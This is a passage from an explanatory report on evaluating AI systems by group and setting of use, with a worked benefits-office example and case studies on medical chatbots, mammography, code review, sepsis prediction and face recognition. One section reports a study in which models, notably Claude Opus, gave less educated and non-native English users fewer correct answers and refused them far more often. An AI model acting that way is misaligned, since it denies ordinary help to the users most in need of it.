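# Evaluating AI systems by group and setting of use, and checking reported results

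## What an average score leaves out

To evaluate an AI system, a tester gives it a set of test cases, scores each output and usually averages the scores into one figure, such as "89% correct". This figure measures how often the system succeeded on those cases. People deciding whether to buy, use or regulate the system generally want to know how well it will work for the people it will serve. That can differ greatly from the average score, because the system may work better for some people than for others, and the people in the test may be unlike those it later serves. An outsider who wants to check the figure needs the test cases, the scored outputs and the software that ran the test, but developers seldom release all three.

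In an invented example, a public benefits office wants an assistant that answers enquiries in English, Spanish and Vietnamese. A tester gives one candidate, System A, 1,000 enquiries and marks each answer right or wrong. System A gets 736 of the 800 English enquiries right (92%), 123 of the 150 Spanish ones (82%) and 30 of the 50 Vietnamese ones (60%). That makes 889 right answers, or 88.9% overall.

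### The terms

An *aggregate score* is one number that averages performance over all test cases, like System A's 88.9%. A *disaggregated evaluation* measures and reports performance separately for each group or condition, as when the tester prints 92%, 82% and 60% next to the total. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for groups of people, such as those based on race and gender, but the arithmetic is the same however the cases are divided. Here, a *group* is any subset of cases that the tester reports separately, whether it is defined by people, language, site, device or type of task. The 50 Vietnamese enquiries are one group, and enquiries typed on a phone could be another.

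The *setting of use* is the users, tasks, tools, workplace and human decisions that surround a system in actual use. At the benefits office, it includes the applicants, the forms they ask about and the clerk who steps in when an answer looks wrong. A test can miss all of this. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a face-verification system that controls entry to a workplace. If a tester feeds it stored photographs, the results don't reflect the lighting at the door or the operator who decides whether to let someone in.

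The other terms concern checking. To *reproduce* a result is to get it again with the same test cases and method. For example, a second team runs System A on the same 1,000 enquiries, with the same settings and marking rules, and gets 88.9%. To *replicate* a result is to test the same claim on new cases or with an independent method. For example, the team collects 1,000 new enquiries at the same office and checks whether System A still answers about 89% correctly. *Verify* is the broadest term, and means to check by any suitable method whether the evidence supports the reported result. An auditor who receives the 1,000 marked answers and counts 889 marked correct has verified the total without running System A.

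The distinction between reproducing and replicating follows the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Under its definitions, researchers reproduce a result using the original data and code, and replicate it in studies that each gather their own data. The National Academies also found that some research communities use the two words the other way round. One was the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which puts badges on papers whose results another team has confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped its two definitions to match other fields, so on older computing papers, such as those from 2019, a "Results Replicated" badge means what "Results Reproduced" means today.

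### Shares and accuracies

One identity connects the aggregate score to the group scores. If every test case belongs to exactly one group, then

$$A = \sum_g w_g \, a_g$$

where $A$ is the aggregate accuracy, $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the test cases and $a_g$ is the system's accuracy on that group. For System A the sum is 0.80 × 92 + 0.15 × 82 + 0.05 × 60, which is 73.6 + 12.3 + 3.0, or 88.9.

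Whoever assembled the test set determined the shares, deliberately or not. If the shares change, the aggregate score changes too, even though the system is the same. Suppose a second office gets 30% of its enquiries in English, 20% in Spanish and 50% in Vietnamese. If System A keeps the same accuracy in each language, it will answer 74% of that office's enquiries correctly. Suppose also that a competitor, System B, is a little worse than System A in English, a little better in Spanish and much better in Vietnamese.

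| | Share at first office | Share at second office | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 30% | 92% | 89% |
| Spanish | 15% | 20% | 82% | 84% |
| Vietnamese | 5% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| **Overall, first office** | | | **88.9%** | **87.6%** |
| **Overall, second office** | | | **74.0%** | **81.0%** |

The first office does slightly better with System A if only the total matters, while the second does much better with System B. Which system is more accurate therefore depends on the office. If the Spanish share stays at 15% and Vietnamese enquiries replace English ones, the lead switches when Vietnamese reaches only 12.5% of the total, where both systems score 86.5%.

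Weighting the three languages equally still assumes a particular mix of enquiries. System B wins under equal weights, with 82.7% to System A's 78.0%, but those averages describe an office that receives a third of its enquiries in each language. The same problem arises when a benchmark averages many tasks. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) points out that a simple average treats every task as equally important.

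The identity also shows how little an overall score can reveal about a small group. Suppose the tester had published only the 88.9% and the number of enquiries in each language. At most 200 of the 889 right answers could have come from Spanish and Vietnamese together, so at least 689 of the 800 English answers must have been right, which puts English accuracy at 86.1% or more. The same reasoning puts Spanish accuracy at 26% or more but gives no minimum above zero for Vietnamese. System A could have failed all 50 Vietnamese enquiries and still scored 88.9% if it did somewhat better in the other languages. Barocas and colleagues give an example of 100 cases, 90 from one group and 10 from another. A system that gets every case right in the larger group and every case wrong in the smaller one has an accuracy of 90%.

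A group with no cases in the test has a share of zero, so its accuracy doesn't count toward the average, and breaking the results down by group later can't reveal it.

A language's small share of use also affects what developers work on. With the first office's mix of languages, raising System A's Vietnamese accuracy from 60% to 90% would add 1.5 points to the total, while raising its English accuracy from 92% to 94% would add 1.6. A developer whose customers look only at the total therefore has slightly more to gain from the English improvement, even though the Vietnamese improvement would make a poor service decent for everybody who writes in that language.

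Public leaderboards, which rank many language models in a single order, have the same problem on a larger scale. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues that one overall ranking can mislead even when nobody tries to manipulate it, because it merges people whose preferences conflict. It proposes replacing the ranking with a small portfolio that preserves opposing preferences. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) instead has users set their own priorities and compare many models under them, which is roughly like letting each office supply its own $w_g$ in the formula.

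### Simpson's paradox

The switch between the two offices resembles Simpson's paradox, in which an association that holds within every group vanishes or reverses in the pooled data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) works through the numbers from Edward Simpson's 1951 paper on a medical treatment. Overall, 50% of patients recovered with the treatment (20 of 40) and 50% without it (6 of 12), so the treatment looks useless. Yet treated patients did better than untreated ones among both men (8 of 13 against 4 of 7) and women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5). Most treated patients were women and most untreated patients were men, so the overall rate for treated patients gives more weight to women, who recovered less often than men with or without the treatment.

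The offices' case is different because neither system is better in every language, and both systems face the same mix of enquiries at each office. With the same mix, a system that was better in every language would also be better overall, so Simpson's paradox could not arise. The ranking changes between offices because the systems have different strengths and the offices have different applicants. Simpson's paradox becomes a danger when someone compares scores from two different test sets. If the developer of System A releases a new version that is one point better in every language and tests it on the second office's mix, it scores 75%. That looks much worse than the old version's 88.9% at the first office.

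### Where the practice comes from

Medicine and engineering began reporting results by group before AI did, sometimes in response to injuries. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, recall that car makers' crash tests gained dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to encourage analysis by subgroup in 1985. After finding that about half of applications for new drugs still did not consistently look for such differences, it explicitly required this analysis in the FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications and New Drug Applications* (1998). The current text of the regulation, eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, still requires effectiveness and safety data by gender, age and race. In face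 recognition, Phillips, Grother and colleagues (2003), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*, tested commercial systems on visa photographs of 37,437 people and found that every system identified men more reliably than women, with a gap that tended to be smaller among older people. The Gender Shades study of 2018 drew wide attention to errors on darker-skinned women. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that rates of false matches were often 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Mitchell and colleagues had presented model cards that January, as short documents that accompany a model and give its results by group and intended use. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues called in *Science* for detailed breakdowns and for the release of the score on every test case.

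Reporting results by group has had critics from the start, and two objections in the comments on the FDA's draft rule apply equally to AI. One commenter thought the rule would bring a "real risk of false positives", meaning differences between groups that are only noise, to protect against a largely theoretical danger. This objection is serious, since System A's 60% in Vietnamese rests on 30 right answers out of 50, and three more would have made it 66%. But an office where half the applicants write in Vietnamese can't avoid that uncertainty by using the total, which includes the same 50 answers and gives them almost no weight. The other commenter called the rule "relatively meaningless" because it covered only data that companies had already collected. Any breakdown is limited in this way, so evaluators have to choose the test cases before the analysis.

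### Two questions for any score

Anyone using a score needs to know whom it holds for and whether others can obtain it, and a score can meet one of these requirements without the other. A second team might reproduce System A's 88.9% exactly and then replicate it on new enquiries from the first office, but the second office would still get 74%. The National Academies call the missing property generalizability, the extent to which results apply in other contexts or populations. Alternatively, a developer might publish accuracy for each of forty languages, from a private test that no outsider can run or inspect. The second office would then have the Vietnamese figure it needs but no good reason to believe it.

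## Defining the claim and the setting of use

"System A is 89% accurate" isn't yet a claim that anyone can test. A tester who set out to check it would have to guess whose enquiries to collect, what counts as a right answer and whether a clerk may correct the assistant before the applicant acts. Two careful testers could guess differently and report very different figures without either making a mistake. A testable claim settles these matters in advance by naming seven things:

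| Part of the claim | What "89% accurate" leaves open at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Users | Do applicants write for themselves, or do relatives and charity workers write for them? |
| Task | Does the assistant answer any question about benefits, or only questions about eligibility, documents and deadlines? |
| Inputs | Do the enquiries arrive as tidy sentences, or as phone messages with typos and missing details? |
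| Tools | Can the assistant search the office's current rules or open an applicant's file? |
| Human role | Does a clerk check answers before applicants see them, afterwards or never? |
| Outcome | Does success mean a correct answer, or an applicant who then does the right thing? |
| Period | Which months and which version of the system does the figure cover, and how long after the answer does the tester look? |

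If a claim doesn't specify the users or tasks it covers, whoever builds the test chooses them by default. On LMArena, a website that ranks language models, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Who Defines "Best"?* analysed 135,634 of these votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts were about programming and software development. More than 1,000 prompts contained only a greeting such as "hi there", but voters picked a winner in 79% of those cases. A benefits office that buys the top-ranked model is relying on a claim about other users with other tasks.

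### Choices in designing the test

The design of a test determines which conclusions it can support. Barocas and colleagues describe the main design choices in evaluations that compare groups of people, and most of these choices also arise in any test of a system in a particular setting.

An evaluation can be designed to show that a gap exists or to find its cause. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted to show that Amazon's face recognition service performed unequally, which requires only a fair comparison. Researchers at Stanford wanted to know why five companies' speech recognition systems made more errors with Black speakers than with white ones, which required a cleverer design. They compared speakers from both groups saying the same sequence of words, so they could be fairly sure that the cause lay in the part of each system that models sounds, not the part that models how words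 follow one another.

The tester also has to decide whether the claim concerns people who have already used the system or people who will use it later. When the newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, it looked at the scores of specific defendants. A benefits office that reviews all of last March's conversations learns how System A served those applicants. To make a claim about next March, the office needs cases that resemble next March's, which are harder to get.

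An evaluation can be confirmatory or exploratory. In a confirmatory evaluation, the tester states a hypothesis beforehand and accounts for everything else that might affect performance, such as the topic and length of the enquiries. This supports a firm conclusion, but Barocas and colleagues think it is most feasible with few groups and few additional factors. In an exploratory evaluation, the tester can look for differences in performance anywhere. If the office tries forty breakdowns and finds that System A does badly on evening messages from phones, it has a hypothesis that it must then test on new cases. Barocas and colleagues think most of the well-known evaluations by group were exploratory.

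Who runs the test and when also matters. A development team knows how the parts of its system fit together and can test them before release, when it can still prevent harm. Outsiders may be more credible, especially if the results embarrass the developer, and may notice problems that the team overlooks. But they can usually only give the system inputs and observe the outputs, often after it has gone on sale. If those outputs aren't public, they can't test it at all. Some developers give outsiders access before release, which combines some of the advantages of both.

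Testing the whole system shows the failures that users will meet, while testing one component helps to locate their source. Component tests can mislead when one part depends on another. A face identification system can't identify a face that the detection step has missed, so a tester who uses only photographs with detected faces won't see those failures. The benefits office would miss failures in the same way if its software sometimes mistook Vietnamese typed without accents for English, and the tester marked only the enquiries that the software had recognised as Vietnamese.

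Finally, evaluators can test a system in the laboratory, on stored or artificial cases, or in place, where people use it for its real purpose. Only an in-place test captures the behaviour of everyone involved, but it costs more and outsiders often can't arrange one. A pilot is a compromise, in which participants use a fully or partly working system on site under tightly controlled conditions. Barocas and colleagues also warn that a test tailored too closely to one setting may not generalise to others.

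### People between the answer and the outcome

Suppose the benefits office cares whether applicants take the right next step, such as sending the right form. Then

$$s = a f + (1 - a) r$$

where $s$ is the share of applicants who take the right step, $a$ is the share of answers that are right, $f$ is the share of applicants who act correctly after a right answer, and $r$ is the share who do so despite a wrong one, usually because a clerk catches the error. A laboratory test of the answers measures only $a$. System A's accuracy in Vietnamese was 60%. If 95% of applicants act correctly on a right answer and a clerk who reads Vietnamese rescues half of the wrong ones, 77% of Vietnamese-speaking applicants take the right step. If the clerk can't read Vietnamese and only 5% of the wrong answers come right, the figure is 59%. The assistant is identical in both cases.

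A trial at Oxford measured how much users can change a result. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) wrote ten medical scenarios with three doctors, who agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible answer might name. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

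Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

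In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, because people often left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. So $a$ itself fell when ordinary people wrote the inputs. $f$ was also low. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

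Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this. They scored the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where the people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores across the scenarios were unrelated to the participants' scores on that measure. The trial is limited because the participants were imagining an illness and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions and perform closer to their exam scores in conversation, but exam scores alone can't show whether they do.

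People and AI can also do better together than people alone. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists read the images and helped them spot cancers. The trial compared two ways of organising the work, so its results describe the combined performance of the radiologists and the software. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI, compared with 73.8% without it. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

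The gain was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports 71.1% with AI and 60% without for women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are harder to read. The exception was in-situ cancer, which has not spread into the surrounding tissue. The two procedures caught 90.7% and 91.8% of these cancers, according to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

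The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than the rate without it, though news reports described the result as a 12% reduction. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end was just below the limit of 1.20. The trial therefore supports the claim that screening with AI is not much worse on interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an interval for the absolute difference that runs from 0.28 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI to 0.70 fewer, so the data are also compatible with no reduction.

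A clinic elsewhere would need to check its own setting before relying on these figures. Hall notes that the trial ran at four Swedish sites with one maker's mammography machines and one AI product, and had no data on race or ethnicity. The machines alone could affect the AI's performance. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* bases the finding in its title on 22,673 mammograms from Siemens, Philips and GE machines.

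### What counts as success

Even when the people and inputs stay the same, the figure can change because the testers define success differently. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The grader runs the project's automated tests on the AI's proposed change, known as a pull request, and counts it as a success if the tests pass. In an actual project, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, reads the change and decides whether to merge it.

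In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one. Five models wrote the pull requests, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the pull requests that passed the automated tests. Their reasons were that some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

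Maintainers are also inconsistent, so METR slipped in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the automated score and the merge rate from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points. Without the human-written changes, METR would have blamed the models for the part of the gap that came from the reviewers' own strictness or inconsistency. Any in-place test that relies on human judgement has the same problem, including one in which caseworkers judge an assistant's answers.

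METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and better prompting might fix many of the faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that automated tests can also be too strict and reject valid code, because their writers meant them to check one particular change. METR checked 27 problems for this error and found only one in which the grader had rejected a valid change. Passing the project's tests is a reasonable outcome to measure, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the code is ready to merge.

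Epic's sepsis model is an older case, and more consequential because hundreds of US hospitals were already using it. The model warns staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic, which sells medical records software, built it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an area under the curve of 76% to 83%. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 50% is no better than guessing. In 2021 researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan and got 63%.

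The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the drop in accuracy mainly to how Epic defined the outcome. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and left out alerts that came after treatment had begun, since staff learn nothing new from those. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. But hospitals buy such a model for early warning, so the Michigan figure was the relevant one. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

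The Michigan figure didn't hold everywhere either. Outside tests of the first model produced areas under the curve from 47% to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, with an area under the curve between 82% and 92%. Each health system had first tuned the model on its own past patients, so the study didn't test the model as Epic ships it.

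Even with local tuning, the settings differed in ways that the area under the curve doesn't show. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait until 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold might miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts per case to catch sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, compared with 4 to 8 over the whole hospital stay. The inputs also limited the claim. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test.

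### When a laboratory test is enough

Developers and buyers often object that in-place tests are slow and expensive, and that newer models are available by the time the results appear. The studies above partly support this. The Swedish trial began recruiting in April 2021 and reported on interval cancers in January 2026. The Oxford trial, published in February 2026, tested models that were already well behind the best available. An office that waited for such evidence on every new model would never finish testing.

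The test need not take long. Bean and colleagues collected their data in eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in all, excluding the cost of the doctors' and researchers' time. The Swedish trial was slow because missed cancers can take two years to appear, but a benefits office can learn within days whether an applicant sent the right form. The scenarios, marking rules and recruitment arrangements can also be reused when the model changes.

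Other forms of in-place testing take fewer resources. At the four health systems, the old sepsis model kept calculating scores in the background while the new one sent the alerts, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The benefits office could similarly have System A draft answers to live enquiries while clerks reply as usual. That would test it on real inputs at no risk to applicants, but would not show how applicants respond to its answers.

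Using a model in live care can also distort the measurement of its accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis partly on the basis of the tests and antibiotics that clinicians ordered, and an alert may have prompted some of those orders. They acknowledge that this could have inflated the new model's measured accuracy, although the overall rate of sepsis didn't change after the model was introduced.

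A laboratory test is enough when the claim is only about the output and the stored cases come from the setting of use. If the office wants software that sorts incoming enquiries by language, and nobody intervenes before the sorting takes effect, a tester can run it on last month's enquiries and count the errors. Developers can also use laboratory tests to compare versions of a component when they need a quick answer and will test the whole system later.

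Laboratory results are often enough to reject a system, too. Suppose the office requires 85% of applicants in each language to take the right next step, and 95% of those who get a right answer do so. System A is 60% accurate in Vietnamese, so clerks would have to guide 70% of the applicants who get wrong answers to the right step. An office that knows its clerks can't do this can reject System A without a pilot. Accepting a system based on laboratory results is harder to justify, particularly if users decide what to type, have to interpret the answer or could suffer serious harm from acting on a wrong one.

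### The claim for the benefits office

For the first office, where most enquiries are in English, the full claim could read:

> Between 1 March and 31 May 2027, at least 85% of applicants who send the office's assistant an enquiry in English, Spanish or Vietnamese will take the correct next step within 14 days. The 85% applies to each language separately. Applicants write for themselves, in their own words, on a phone or computer, and ask about eligibility, documents or deadlines. The assistant is the version of System A installed on 1 March, and it has access to the office's published rules but not to case files. If an applicant questions an answer, a clerk who reads the applicant's language checks it by the end of the next working day. Two caseworkers who have not seen the assistant's answer decide what the correct step was.

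Testing the claim requires a confirmatory, in-place test of the whole system, which a three-month pilot would provide. The office could run the pilot with outside evaluators, who would have less reason than the vendor to favour a good result. Grouping applicants by language is provisional, because other groups may matter as much. The claim also doesn't cover whether the assistant improves on the office's present service. Applicants might do just as well with the website and a telephone, so the office would need a comparison group to show an improvement, as in the Oxford and Swedish trials.

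The pilot could show that the claim is false even if the overall result looked good. Suppose that, in every language, 95% of applicants who get a right answer act on it correctly, and clerks correct half of the wrong answers. Then the right step is taken by 91.4% of English speakers, 86.9% of Spanish speakers and 77.0% of Vietnamese speakers. With the first office's mix of languages, the overall rate is 90.0%, but the claim is false for Vietnamese speakers.

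## Choosing which groups and conditions to report

Testing the benefits office's claim separately in each language could still miss a failure within one language. Among Spanish speakers, 86.9% took the right step, which is above the 85% threshold. But suppose a quarter of them write hurried, misspelt messages on a phone, and only 70% of that quarter take the right step. The rate for the other Spanish speakers would then be 92.5%, and the claim would still hold for Spanish speakers overall.

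An evaluator can find groups to report by asking whom the system affects and whom similar systems have harmed, by listing the technical conditions in which it runs, or by searching its errors for unexpected patterns. Each approach misses groups that the others find.

### People and known harms

Evaluators often start with groups that are already disadvantaged, because errors that affect them can compound existing injustices, as Barocas and colleagues point out. The best-known example is the 2018 Gender Shades study, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one existing collection of test photographs and 4.4% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru instead used portraits from the parliamentary websites of three African and three Nordic countries, whose parliaments had roughly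 equal numbers of women and men.

The programs made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or on darker-skinned people overall. Comparing only women with men, and darker with lighter skin, would have understated how often the programs failed on darker-skinned women. Lighting and pose were fairly constant across the portraits, but the researchers did not account for age, hairstyle, glasses or image resolution, so the study is better evidence that a gap existed than of what caused it.

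The study's error rates are now out of date. Microsoft, which made one of the programs, quickly improved its results for Black women by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Guessing gender is also a different task from recognising a face, so the study can't show whether a face recognition system treats people equally.

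Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford also chose their groups by race in their 2020 speech recognition study. That showed whom the systems were failing, but a developer trying to fix how the systems modelled sounds would also want groups defined by accent or pronunciation. The systems have since changed, so anyone buying speech recognition today would have to repeat the comparison.

A chatbot might answer the same question differently depending on the user's background. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They gave 1,817 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, with and without a short user biography before each question. There were 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions.

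On the misconception questions, all three models gave significantly fewer right answers to less educated users and to non-native speakers of English. On the science questions, the drop was clearest for Claude Opus, while GPT-4's was small enough to be due to chance. Users who were both less educated and non-native speakers got the worst answers overall. Claude Opus also refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models refused them no more often than usual. A tester who counted only wrong answers would have missed the part of this gap that came from refusals.

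The size of these effects is uncertain. Language models wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such portraits tend to be caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. Few people introduce themselves before asking a question, although chatbots that remember earlier conversations may have as much information about them as the biographies gave. All the questions were in English, and the models are now more than two years old. The benefits office could still use the design by writing the same enquiry in fluent and in halting English and comparing System A's answers. Any consistent difference would come from the writing, because the question would be the same.

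### Combinations of groups

Face recognition now provides the most detailed results by group. Its known harms can also help evaluators decide which errors to count. The Federation of American Scientists notes that by March 2026 the US had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after mistaken face matches, most of them of Black people. False matches therefore matter at least as much as missed ones when police use the technology.

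British police run about 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec software the police used. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. In 3,914 of the searches, the person was not among the images, so any match was false. The table gives the share of these searches that returned a match at a threshold of 0.8.

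| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| **All volunteers** | **3.8%** | **1.5%** | **2.7%** |

The 5.5% rate for Black people is not accurate for either Black women or Black men. Overall, women had a higher rate than men, but among Asian volunteers the men's rate was higher, although that difference could be due to chance.

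The laboratory chose these ethnic groups because they are the largest in the population and in arrest records. This choice is sensible, but it leaves out smaller groups. The report gives no separate results for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity.

The report also discusses whose group to count. A false match harms the person in the database, whom the police may now suspect, rather than the unknown person in the search photograph. The two usually belong to the same group, so how often each group is harmed depends partly on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to follow arrest numbers, their share fell to 9% and white men's rose from 4% to 29%. Both results are correct, but only the second approximates what happens in police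 work.

*FRTE Demographics*, from the US agency NIST, divides people into 50 groups by combining five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST compares photographs of two different people from the same group and counts how often an algorithm mistakes them for the same person. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that the overall rate is 3 in 100,000.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that, in figures from March 2025, the most accurate system made 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Comparing the groups by region alone gives a ratio of about 17. Among the ten best systems, the ratio of false matches averaged 23 for West Africans compared with Eastern Europeans, 4.6 for women compared with men, and 2.9 for people over 65 compared with those aged 20 to 35.

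The ratio of 358 compares one of the worst-served of 50 groups with one of the best. Picking extremes in this way can exaggerate the gap, because some groups' results are extreme partly by luck. The Federation also warns that dividing one noisy estimate by another amplifies the noise, and that cameras, lighting and wrongly labelled photographs may differ between countries. The chief scientist of a leading vendor told the Federation that the company sees a ratio of only about 1.5 between racial groups in practice. That figure is a vendor's account of its own field, and even a ratio much smaller than 358 would matter to someone arrested by mistake. NIST's table also compares each algorithm's worst group with the average of all groups, which depends less on a single lucky group.

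### Technical conditions

A system's performance can vary as much with where it is used as with who it is used on. Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives results for one such system by location and date. The system recognised 84% of the volunteers on the watchlist on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another day at Piccadilly Circus, a statistically significant difference. Recognition rates for groups defined by ethnicity and gender ranged from 86% to 94%, but that variation could be due to chance. Every day of filming was bright and sunny, so the test did not measure performance in rain or darkness.

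A system's settings are also conditions to report, because changing them can change the gaps between groups. When the laboratory raised the Cognitec threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, false matches disappeared for every group, and so did the gap in false matches between groups. But the software also found fewer of the people who were in the database, and the drop was uneven. At 0.8 it had found about 99% of each group, while at 0.9 it found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

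Evaluators need results at the setting people will use, which may not be the setting that treats groups most equally. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces successfully pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

Easy test conditions can completely hide a gap between groups. The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested on the same collection of photographs. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the Idemia system found everyone who was in the database and falsely matched no one, in every group and across a range of thresholds. This is much better than Cognitec's result, but the volunteers' photographs were generally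 of good quality, whereas police searches often start with images from security cameras, doorbells or phones. If no group has any errors, the test can't show which group would have more errors on blurred images, so image quality should have been one of the reported conditions.

Differences between groups can also depend on conditions. In *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from June 2026, Grother (2026) gives miss rates for one algorithm in searches of 1.6 million border photographs. Men were generally easier to recognise than women, but among people first photographed as young teenagers and searched for ten years later, the algorithm missed 22.3% of the males and 15.5% of the females. Reporting results by sex alone would have hidden this reversal.

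At the benefits office, the obvious conditions are language, device, message length and type of question. Language is the hardest to test well. If the tester translates the same 200 English enquiries into Spanish and Vietnamese, any gap in results must come from the language or the translation, because the questions are identical. But applicants don't write like translators, and Vietnamese speakers may ask about different things. Real enquiries reflect both differences, so a gap in those results could come from the language or the topic. The office should use real enquiries to decide whether the assistant serves Vietnamese speakers well enough and, if it doesn't, use translated ones to help find out why.

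### Searching the errors

Some failures belong to no group that anybody would have listed. To look for them, the tester needs item-level results, meaning the system's output and score on each test case. Machine learning researchers call the search slice discovery. One simple version, applied to System A's 800 English enquiries, goes as follows:

1. Run each enquiry through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists.
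2. Use a clustering program to sort the enquiries into, say, 40 clusters of similar messages, without using the scores.
3. Calculate the error rate in each cluster and rank the clusters from worst to best.
4. Read the worst clusters and write a description of each that a colleague could apply to a new enquiry without seeing the system's answer.
5. Collect new enquiries, have a colleague sort them by the description, and compare the error rates of those that fit and those that don't.

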